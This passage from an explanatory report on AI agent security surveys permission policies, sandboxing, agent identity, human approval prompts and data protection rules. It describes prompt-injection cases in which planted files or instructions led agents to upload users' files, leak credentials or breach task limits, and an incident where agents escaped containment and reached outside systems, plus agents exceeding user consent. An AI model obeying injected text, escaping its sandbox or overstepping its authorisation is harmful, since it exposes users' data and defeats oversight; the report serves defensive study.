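Progent was less effective on a harder benchmark. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested it on DTap, which covers 14 fields of work and uses attacks devised by an automated agent instead of fixed templates. Progent reduced attack success only from 38.7% to 31.1% on DTap, compared with a fall from 62.5% to 7.1% in the same paper's AgentDojo tests. Much of Progent's apparent strength thus depends on which attacks it faces.

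### Limits that add up over a task

Rules that check each call separately also miss harm that builds up over several calls. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service again and again. The agent is allowed to restart the service, so every call passes the check, but the repeated restarts keep the service down.

Their system, RATION, therefore keeps running totals. Some limits come from the user's request, such as a named recipient, at most 200 dollars per transfer or at most three emails in total. Others come from records of which tools the agent used on similar tasks, how many calls it made, how many of those changed something and how many tokens it used. By default, the threshold for each quantity is the level that 95% of earlier harmless runs did not exceed. RATION blocks a call that breaks a limit from the request. If the agent passes a threshold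 based on past runs, RATION holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider and then raises that threshold by half.

On DTap, attack success fell to 16.5%, and the agent under attack completed 69.1% of its users' tasks, compared with 65.7% without a defence. On AgentDyn, attack success fell from 53.7% to 1.4%. When not under attack, the agent completed 63.3% of tasks, compared with 68.3% without a defence. Most of the protection came from limits based on the user's request.

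RATION instead estimates what a new request needs from what similar requests needed. The tests favoured this approach because the records it used came from other tasks in the same benchmark, so a new request usually resembled something in them. When a request fits no known category, RATION allows every tool and applies its loosest thresholds, so the least familiar tasks get the weakest protection. Attackers who optimised their text against RATION succeeded up to 15.7% of the time in one field, mainly by tampering with tool descriptions. Restoring the original descriptions before each run cut this to 1.2%.

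### From a sentence to a policy

Progent and RATION both rely on a language model to turn the user's words into rules, and nobody has a general way to check that translation.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines a correct translation as one where the user's sentence and the formal policy allow the same actions in every situation the agent could reach. A user who writes "pay the invoices that are due" has probably not thought about whether that includes an invoice due tomorrow or a late fee, so the sentence has no exact meaning for the policy to match. Any automatic check of the match is therefore a judgement that can be wrong.

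The paper breaks the problem into three parts. Software needs fixed definitions for words such as "sensitive" or "trusted site". The check must become reliable enough to justify combining it with strict enforcement, perhaps by restricting the forms that requests and policies can take. Finally, policies need a bound on how far they can drift from the user's intention as the task develops.

Research on an easier problem gives a sense of the error rates. Organisations write access rules in ordinary sentences, such as "nurses may read the records of patients on their own ward". *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) uses a model to fill in a fixed template for each sentence and a conventional program to do the rest. The resulting rules were faithful for 95.7% of sentences, compared with 90.3% for the best of the other systems tested. A second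 check, comparing each rule with its original sentence, caught 26 of 31 real errors. In 18 of 714 sentences, a label lost a word that narrowed what the rule covered. In a live system, such a label would grant more access than the organisation intended.

If an assistant turned 20 requests a day into one rule each with the same reliability, it would get about six rules wrong a week, and the check would miss about one of them. Some of the errors would only block a legitimate action. But the sentences in the study were written as rules, unlike a request such as "sort out the travel for Thursday", so the error rate for agents is likely to be higher.

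*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) also finds that the main difficulty is interpreting the sentence. Models are already fairly good at producing the code. If a condition is missing, the policy can still compile and run but give too many people access.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways forward, none of which yet comes with formal guarantees. The system can show the user a readable summary of the proposed permissions to approve, narrow or reject, an organisation can approve templates in advance for common tasks, or researchers can develop a formal theory of what everyday requests authorise. Templates look like the most practical option for now, since a company that pays invoices every week can take the time to get that one policy right. However, they don't cover tasks that nobody foresaw. Summaries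 could cover new tasks, but a summary short enough for an ordinary user to judge may omit details that the software enforces.

### Forbidding dangerous combinations

A developer who can't predict an agent's tasks still knows which tools it has. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The SANS guidance on agents includes the same warning.

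Willison's main example is a GitHub connector that had all three capabilities by itself. It could read public messages from anyone, open private projects, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. The danger is greater for people who combine connectors themselves, because each can look harmless alone. The third capability is the easiest to overlook, since even a tool that loads an image or shows a link can send stolen data out. Willison distrusts products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, and advises users to avoid combining the three capabilities.

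Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule under which an agent may have at most two of three properties in one session. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. A task that needs all three requires supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers payments and deleted files as well as leaks.

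Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways. The right-hand column is an assessment of what each leaves open.

| Property given up | Meta's version of the assistant | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | An attacker can break into a trusted sender's mailbox |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Runs in a test environment with no real data | The assistant is of little use to anybody |
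| External action | Sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The person may not read the draft carefully |

An agent can sometimes change its configuration midway through a task. It might research a topic on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens the company's files. It must not regain that ability, because it could then send out what it had read.

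The rule is easy to apply and requires no translation of the user's request, which makes it a good first test for any new product. It limits the damage from an injection even if the model follows the injected instructions. But many of the most useful agents, such as an assistant that pays invoices from a mailbox, need all three properties, and the rule then requires human supervision. The rule also would not have stopped the subscription renewal, since Meta says that it does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges and should supplement least privilege.

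### Identities and short-lived credentials

A company can't give an agent narrow permissions if the agent logs in as its user. Many agents work with shared or borrowed credentials, so the systems they reach can't distinguish an agent's requests from a person's. Giving each agent its own identity would let those systems apply different rules to it and block it without locking out the user.

OpenAI recommends tying credentials to tasks. For the email assistant, that could work as follows:

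1. The user asks the assistant to pay the invoices that are due. The company's identity system issues a task token, a digital pass that names the user, the running agent, the purpose and the limits.
2. The harness exchanges the token for a credential that can only read the mailbox and expires after a few minutes.
3. When an invoice is ready, the harness exchanges the token again, this time for a credential that can only pay invoices.
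4. If the assistant tries to renew a subscription, the renewal falls outside the purpose on the token. The identity system issues nothing, and the assistant has to ask for a new grant.

The model never needs to see the credentials, so injected text cannot make it reveal them. The records connect each payment to a user, an agent and a task, which partly addresses the Valencia workshop's complaint about attribution. An administrator who suspects an attack can block new credentials and cancel those already issued. OpenAI's guide states the principle that a tool connection is "not permission to use every capability it exposes".

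In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence to address the same problem, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, their questions included whether an agent should keep one identity or get a new one for each task, and how least privilege can work when an agent's needs change. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* lists the existing standards they considered, including OAuth, which lets people give one app limited access to another.

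The proposal drew more than 600 responses, and in October NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have an identity of its own, traceable to whoever launched it, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. What an agent may do should be separate from what it decides to try, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The work is still open, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* invites comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" is the US government's new term for AI.)

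Anthropic gives its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, a limited token for each session, which an administrator can revoke without affecting the user's login. Anthropic's engineers have not settled whether agents in general should have their own identity or inherit the user's permissions, but they expect a blend of the two.

Someone still has to decide what access these credentials should allow. The refusal in the fourth step above depends on whether the task token distinguishes paying an invoice from renewing a contract, which again requires translating a sentence into a policy. A short lifetime also helps less against a hijacked agent than against a stolen password, because the agent can misuse a credential within seconds of receiving it.

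### Containing the agent

When nobody can predict exactly what an agent should do, its makers can still limit what it can reach. Anthropic's engineers describe three designs for this, which differ mainly in where the agent's code runs.

| Product | Where code runs | What it can reach | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in the current session | No access to the user's own files, and no lasting workspace |
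| Claude Code | A sandbox on the user's computer | It can read files and write in the project folder, with no network access by default | The user has to understand commands to judge exceptions |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder that the user selects | It is slower to start, and the company's security software can't see inside |

Claude Code's design assumes its user is a programmer. Its sandbox cut the number of permission prompts by 84%, but a process outside the sandbox decides whether the restrictions apply to each command, so a persuasive prompt injection or a careless click can get a command to run without them. Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge shell code, so Anthropic runs it in a virtual machine, a boundary that no click can remove. The virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system,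 and the user's passwords stay outside it.

Strict isolation also caused trouble for Cowork, which first ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine and so became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop out and kept code execution inside. It also lets connectors on the user's computer run outside the machine, and leaves companies to decide which ones to allow.

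Two failures that Anthropic disclosed are more informative than the designs themselves. In one, a programmer downloaded a project to review it, and the project's settings file contained a hook, a command that runs automatically. Claude Code read the settings while starting up, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so an attacker's command could run before the user had agreed to anything. Outside researchers reported three flaws of this general type between mid-2025 and January 2026. Anthropic fixed the problem by having Claude Code read a project's settings only after the user accepts the trust prompt.

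The other failure involved Anthropic's own service, which Cowork's network filter had to allow for the product to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The filter allowed the upload because the address was on its list. Anthropic now checks that each request carries the virtual machine's own session token, which a request made with the attacker's key lacks.

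The engineers had thought of the list as the addresses an agent may contact, but they now describe it as a "capability grant". Every function available at an allowed address is open to the agent and to anyone who hijacks it. A company that lets a coding agent download public code from a website also lets it publish there, unless something checks the type of request. Approving `ping` in Claude Code had the same effect on a smaller scale. Permissions therefore have to name functions and accounts as well as addresses, and writing that detail brings back the work that containment was supposed to avoid.

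Even with such holes, containment suits unknown tasks better than detailed rules do, because the boundary can stay the same when the task changes. Claude can analyse a spreadsheet or write a game in a temporary container under the same restrictions. Containment weakens as users add connectors, because an agent with access to a mailbox and a bank account can do serious harm without leaving its sandbox.

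### Containment against capable models

A capable enough model might find weaknesses in the boundary that the people who built it missed. The most serious known case is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that containment failed because three security principles were violated. Complete mediation failed because the controls covered direct connections but not indirect ones. Secure information flow failed because runs that should have been separate could affect each other. Least privilege failed because access granted for a narrow purpose allowed much more, as it did at Cowork's allowed address.

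The paper concludes that containment can work if its builders apply the principles to the entire boundary, including shared services. That is a fair conclusion, and some of the models' own safeguards were off at the time, so containment depended on the boundary more than it normally would. But the standard is demanding. The builders have to find every indirect path, because the agent can search for as long as its task runs and needs only one.

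The paper accepts that such a boundary is difficult to build and validate, particularly when it depends on large, general-purpose services. Such a service can do many things the agent's task doesn't require, and each is another possible path. This is a reason to prefer small components built for one job.

New components bring their own risk, however. Anthropic's engineers found that well-tested components such as virtual machines held up, while the parts they had written themselves failed. Their account covers models only up to Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, so even the well-tested components may not hold up against stronger models.

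### Measuring what tasks need

Companies that already run agents have much of the missing evidence in their logs. With users' consent, researchers could take a random sample of finished tasks and have reviewers mark which tool calls each task needed. A model would then write a policy for each task from the user's request alone, and researchers would count how many tasks the policies would have blocked and how many unnecessary permissions they granted. If policies fixed at the start blocked only a few per cent of tasks and granted few unnecessary permissions, most permissions could be set at the start. If they blocked a third, developers would need to update policies during the task, as Progent does, and whether that was practical would depend on the number of approvals per task.

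The same policies should then be tested against attackers who know them. Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol in which the attacker optimises against the deployed rules, and the results include how often the system asks a person for approval. The most useful addition would be an attacker who may use only calls that the policy permits, since no rule checker can refuse those. The damage such an attacker could do, in money moved or files leaked, is a better measure of a policy than the share of forbidden calls it blocks.

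Containment needs a separate test because whether it fails depends on the model. Testers could put the strongest available models, with safeguards off, into each common type of sandbox, on a closed network with the usual package servers and proxies. They would explicitly order each model to reach a marked file outside the sandbox. If none succeeded in several hundred long runs, developers could reasonably give agents broad permissions inside a sandbox for work that is easy to undo. A result for one model may not hold for its successor, so testers would have to repeat the test with every major release.

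## Can human approval serve as a safeguard?

When no rule can settle whether an agent should act, most designs leave the decision to a person. Progent requires a user's approval before it widens an agent's permissions, and Meta's Rule of Two requires supervision for any task that needs all three risky properties. This makes sense because users often know things that no policy contains, such as whether the company still wants a subscription that its invoice agent is about to renew.

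Asking for approval helps only if the user considers each request. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to be so easy to use that people would apply it correctly by habit. Approval prompts are easy to use, but nearly all of them concern harmless actions, so people form a habit of approving them.

### What people do with permission prompts

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed permission to write a file, run a command or use the network. Users approved about 93% of the prompts, and Anthropic saw signs of fatigue within weeks. It first responded with a sandbox, which eliminated most of the prompts. The approval rate has since reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

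A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users' settings are better evidence of how closely they supervise the agent. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

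The company also tested users' attention directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

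Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the automated alternative. The testers also weren't risking their own files, so real users may do better. The decline during a session is consistent with fatigue, but testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could also explain some of it. But 13.6% is so low that real users could do several times better and still miss most dangerous commands.

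People did better in a shorter test with plainer questions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven.

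Another group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. It blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some late recruits to this group without randomisation, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the rules clearly did little to replace prompts.

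Asking for approval more often can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with every request, and finds that the safest policy requests approval for fewer actions than it could. The study involved no human subjects, but the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with this result. The Coalition for Secure AI calls the problem "control fatigue" and warns that it turns safeguards into "security theater". It advises organisations to maximise oversight while minimising interventions, by setting limits in advance and reserving human review for high-risk or unusual events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show reviewers a harmless-looking summary.

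### What a reviewer needs

Jenkins and colleagues set out four conditions for oversight (power, information, authority and procedures) that help to explain why permission prompts fail. A prompt gives the user the power to refuse, and the user normally has the authority to do so, but tends to lack the information needed to decide.

A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about how agents handled files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do.

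Sometimes even a clear description of the next action is not enough for a user to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the individual invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the user cannot tell from the request that the file breaks the original instruction.

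They gave 80 volunteers one of four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
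| The same facts, with a sentence stating their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The volunteers also had good reason to be suspicious, because half of the requests were bad, whereas a real user might see one bad request in a thousand.

Better prompts also take longer to answer. A person who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes with the shortest version and 55 minutes with the last. Informative prompts are therefore practical only if the agent rarely asks for approval.

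Most products give little attention to the fourth condition, procedures, and offer only a choice between yes and no. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools make clear whether an action is reversible and let users reject a whole approach as well as a single step. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since a tired user may have approved without checking.

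### An automatic reviewer

Anthropic has answered approval fatigue by giving most of the reviewing to a model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Fixed rules let through low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing the project's own code.
2. A separate check scans what the tools return. If a web page seems to contain an injection, the check adds a warning before the agent reads it.
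3. A classifier reviews each remaining action. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's explanations nor the tool results. The agent therefore cannot talk it into approving, and text planted in a file does not reach it directly.
4. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The second pass reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%.
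5. A blocked agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

The reviewer caught about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user allowed. This figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 91%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. Software that translates a sentence into a policy has the same difficulty.

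In the experiment with paid testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Neither would have stopped another 110. A person answering a stream of prompts is therefore a poor second check on the reviewer.

An outside evaluation by Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, gives mixed evidence on how much such reviewers help. It ran 720 injection attempts, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models with the reviewer on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with all safeguards off, so the test could hardly show a benefit. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the reviewer in Codex cut attack success substantially, from 19.03% to 5.83%, but many attacks still succeeded.

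In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automatic reviewer the default on its individual and team plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When the user's request is the attack

Both a human approver and an automatic reviewer rely on the user's intentions to judge what is safe, which can fail when an attacker has deceived the user. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a tricked employee told Claude to send out cloud credentials, and Claude nearly always obeyed. A permission prompt would have gone to that same employee.

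Even when a user clearly wants a task done, that is poor evidence that the task is harmless. Anthropic's engineers concluded that only controls in the agent's environment could have reliably stopped this attack: network rules that block the upload whoever requests it, and file restrictions that keep the credentials out of reach. The working prompt remained a risk after the exercise because the engineers discussed it on Slack, which some of the company's agents read. When somebody pointed this out, they added a marker to the thread that would show whether an agent had picked the prompt up.

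Anthropic has since told its automatic reviewer never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets outside, even at the user's request. A user who insists must leave auto mode or run the command personally. This extra step would give a deceived employee a reason to stop and think. The rule works only if the reviewer model recognises the action, and in an earlier test the reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

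### Counting the questions an agent has to ask

Because people's attention is limited, a defence is more valuable if it lets an agent work safely with fewer approval requests. Kolluri and colleagues propose measuring this as autonomy, the share of consequential actions an agent can carry out without approval while security holds. They test it with two figures. Let *v* be the number of tool calls in a task that a person must approve because the security policy cannot clear them.

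- **Human-in-the-loop load** is the sum of *v* over all the tasks the agent completes.
- **TCR@k** is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v* ≤ *k*. TCR@0 counts only tasks completed without any approval, and TCR@∞ allows any number.

Their agent, PRUDENTIA, uses the labels of information-flow control and plans its work to avoid questions. Before opening untrusted data, the model has to explain why it needs the data and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. Ordinary software decides when to ask the user, so injected text cannot talk the agent out of asking. These are the results on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, averaged over five runs:

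| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

The gap in approval requests between PRUDENTIA and FIDES was larger with o4-mini. PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, but PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%).

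The evaluation of PRUDENTIA also used WASP, a benchmark in which an agent comments or votes on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages that contain planted instructions. Depending on the model and site, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, and it needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task. No attack diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. However, WASP is an easy test for this design because an agent can comment or vote without reading what other people wrote.

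The new measure changes how defences compare because it counts the questions an undefended agent should ask. Compared with an ordinary agent that asks before each consequential action, labels alone raise the share of AgentDojo tasks finished without interrupting anyone by almost half, and PRUDENTIA more than doubles it.

Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user would stop every attack that reaches a prompt. If real users catch far fewer, the ordinary agent is less secure than the comparison suggests, which strengthens the case for labels. But the same errors would weaken PRUDENTIA, which also asks users for approval, especially when one click endorses a whole email. The approval load counts only completed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing more often. Readers therefore need the completion rate as well. Labels address attacks but not mistakes such as a duplicate payment.

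Claude Code no longer asks about most actions by default, so a fair baseline for many users is an agent with an automatic reviewer. Any harmful actions the reviewer misses have to count against that baseline.

### Steps, plans and whole runs

A person can approve each step, approve a plan before work starts, or supervise the run and interrupt when something looks wrong. People seem to move from the first approach to the last as they gain confidence. Anthropic reports that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often.

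Approving each step suits rare actions that are hard to undo and easy to describe, such as paying a new supplier or publishing a document. For the email assistant, software could allow payments to known accounts and ask the user only about new ones. A useful approval prompt would show that the account number came from a hidden comment in a delivery notice. Kolluri and colleagues expect that labels could supply this information, because attackers cannot alter them.

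Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans probably reflect disagreements about design rather than danger, but the rejections show that people read plans. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 48 people used four forms of oversight on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based forms, but users were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared. Plan approval therefore suits work with predictable steps, such as renaming a function throughout a program. It offers little protection if the agent can depart from the plan after reading a hostile file, so software must hold the agent to the plan, as CaMeL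 does.

Supervision works best when mistakes are visible and reversible. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed defects that made a check fail, but often missed those that passed the available checks and remained confident in the result. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), supervising an agent made people less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks, but divided their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen. A person can reasonably supervise a coding agent that works on a copy of a project with good tests, but not a team of agents that works overnight.

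Products can combine these forms. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

Existing experiments are short, and most contain far more harmful actions than real work does. A better experiment would randomly assign people to approve steps, approve plans, supervise runs or rely on an automatic reviewer, then follow them for a month as they used an agent for their own work. With their advance consent, the software would occasionally substitute a harmful action without warning and block it before it ran. The researchers would count the harmful actions each group stopped, the legitimate work it refused and the minutes it spent. About 100 people per group, with one test each, could distinguish a 14% detection rate from a 30% rate, but smaller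 differences would require many more people. If people still stopped most harmful actions at the end of the month, developers could rely on approval for rare, serious decisions. If detection fell to the level of Anthropic's testers, setting firm limits before a run would protect people better than answering questions during it.

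## Do purpose limits, data minimisation and consent survive open-ended tasks?

A person who approves an agent's payment can check the account and the amount, but usually not what personal data the agent gathered and passed on before asking for approval. European data protection law also covers that data. Under this law, the controller should know the purpose of the processing and the data needed for it before processing starts, but an agent's controller cannot list the data beforehand.

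Regulators mostly hold that the existing rules still apply and that companies must build them into their agents. Jenkins and colleagues, who reported the Valencia workshop, think consent and related concepts no longer fit.

### One business trip

Suppose Elena asks her employer's travel assistant to book a trip to Paris for a client meeting. She mentioned in an email last week that she needs a hotel with a lift because of a knee operation.

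1. The assistant searches her calendar and mailbox for the details. It needs two dates and an address, but the messages it opens also describe her operation and a colleague's divorce.
2. The harness sends all this to an outside company's language model, and may send it again at every later step.
3. The assistant gives a hotel her name, her dates and her reason for wanting a lift. The hotel turns out to be full, so the assistant tries another. The first hotel keeps data it has no use for.
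4. A booking site asks the visitor to accept marketing cookies. The assistant clicks "accept", and Elena never sees the question.
5. The assistant saves a note that Elena has trouble with stairs. Months later it uses the note to help a manager choose staff for a site inspection, a purpose for which nobody collected the information.

All of this can happen without an attacker or a fault in the model. A regulator could still object to every step, but would first have to establish who was responsible for it.

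The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a 71-page guide from Spain's data protection authority, suggests starting with the same work done by people. An employer that uses an agent to arrange travel should ask what the law would require if an office assistant or an outside travel agency did the job. The employer remains the controller. The roles of the other companies depend on what the agent does with them:

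| What the agent does | Role of the outside company |
|---|---|
| Looks up an exchange rate, with nothing that identifies Elena | None in data protection law |
| Sends her calendar to an outside language model that plans the trip | Processor |
| Collects an employee's bills from a car hire firm | Separate controller |
| Runs entirely on another company's service | That company is a processor |
| Uses a service that keeps the data to train its own models | The service has a purpose of its own, which the employer must check |

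The comparison with a travel agency discourages companies from treating an agent as a legal novelty, but it leaves out some of the data flows. Unlike a human travel agent, an AI agent may send all of Elena's correspondence, including messages about her operation, to another company each time it considers a hotel. The AEPD accepts that an agent's components can add their own data processing, and it wants the employer to document each data flow and identify every company that receives data.

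The guide leaves out domestic use, where the roles are less clear. If Elena booked a holiday through a consumer assistant, the GDPR would not apply to her household activity, but it would apply to the company that supplied the assistant. The company might only carry out her instructions, but if it also decided to keep her preferences and use them to improve its product, it would be a controller.

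### What regulators have said

The AEPD warns against both "irrational rejection" of agents and uncritical acceptance. It argues that an agent can sometimes protect privacy better than the process it replaces. For example, if an agent contacts travel sites on a traveller's behalf, those sites may be unable to track the traveller's browser. The AEPD also states that using an agent is never a purpose in itself. An employer therefore needs no new legal basis for adding one, unless the agent causes extra processing.

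*Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of a January 2026 report by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is not formal guidance and is more openly uncertain. It insists that organisations stay responsible for what their agents do with personal data. They may lose some control over an agent's behaviour, but they still decide whether to deploy it.

The ICO's main worry about purpose limitation is that organisations will define purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do. "Supporting employees" would cover both Elena's hotel and the manager's site inspection, whereas "booking business travel" would cover only the hotel. The ICO also says organisations should not give an agent access to data "just because it might be useful in the future". Some of the people it consulted wanted users to choose at the outset what an agent may see, perhaps widening its access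 as it proves reliable. Others preferred to give the agent more context from the start, because that helps it perform better. The ICO considers it unclear which technical measures will reconcile these approaches.

By November the ICO was preparing formal guidance, due in spring 2027. In the blog post *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, ICO executive director Malcolm (2026) acknowledges "novel questions" about how the law applies, for example when an agent's access to data keeps changing. In the same week the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution, co-sponsored by the ICO, on privacy-protective agents.

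Ireland's Data Protection Commission matters most in practice because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) reviews five years of its AI supervision. According to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, the review covers about 180 products and services, and 72% of the supervisors' decisions involved transparency. The regulator had dealt with five companies about launching agents and found that it was still unclear how those agents process personal data.

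On 4 December the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) announced that several companies had committed, after talks with the regulator, to drop plans to train AI models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could reach. The regulator stated that such training breaches the GDPR, and that people who write to an agent's user probably don't know the agent can read their messages.

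The commitments show that current law can change what agent makers do. But they are a fairly easy case, because training is a separate purpose that a company chooses in advance, and a regulator can object before it begins. The law is harder to apply to the note about Elena's knee, since no person decided to use it for the inspection.

### Memory that expires

An agent without memory could not have made that mistake. The AEPD advises companies to divide memory by purpose, case and user, but doesn't ask them to give it up. Elena's assistant could keep travel notes apart from staffing decisions, so that it couldn't use the note about stairs when the manager plans the inspection. Dividing memory also limits attacks. If a customer service agent stores past complaints to help it answer new ones, a customer could use prompt injection to extract details of other people's cases. Where a task doesn't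 need memory, the AEPD wants an option to switch storage off, which is different from telling the model to ignore what it has stored.

*From Rights to Runtime*, an opinion piece by Navaie of Lancaster University, argues that agents need controls that turn existing rights into features users can see and engineers can test, not a new theory of privacy. Memory should be "optional, bounded, and visible". In the paper's example of a trip to Paris, the agent remembers details only for that task, unless the user opts in to keeping them for 30 days. Each stored item shows its purpose and expiry date.

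If the user deletes an item, the deletion has to reach everything made from it, including transcripts, summaries, caches and embeddings (numerical versions of text used to search by meaning), as well as copies in partner companies' systems. Engineers can't easily edit old backups, so they remove the item if they restore one. The user gets a receipt only after the other systems have confirmed the deletion.

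Jenkins and colleagues doubt that memory can be separated so neatly from an agent's ability to work. Some agents rewrite their own instructions based on experience. If Elena's assistant has written itself an instruction to pick hotels with lifts for her whole team, deleting the original note leaves that instruction in place. The software could record which notes led to which instructions, but only if it did so from the start. A receipt from a partner is also only that company's own claim.

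Short expiry dates reduce all these problems but make assistants less useful. The loss is small for a travel assistant that forgets a hotel after 30 days, but large for a personal assistant that forgets its user's habits every month.

### Checking data on the way out

Navaie also wants a check on every tool call that sends data outside. The software asks whether the use fits the declared purpose, whether the purpose requires each field, and whether the rules permit the destination and its country. For the trip, the policy might look like this:

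```
purpose:  trip planning      destination: hotel service
allow:    city, dates, room type
redact:   passport number
region:   EU
```

If the assistant's call includes the city, the dates and a passport number, the check removes the passport number and lets the rest through. If the call also includes a medical history, the whole call fails because that field is on neither list. The check blocks all data to a destination that has no rule.

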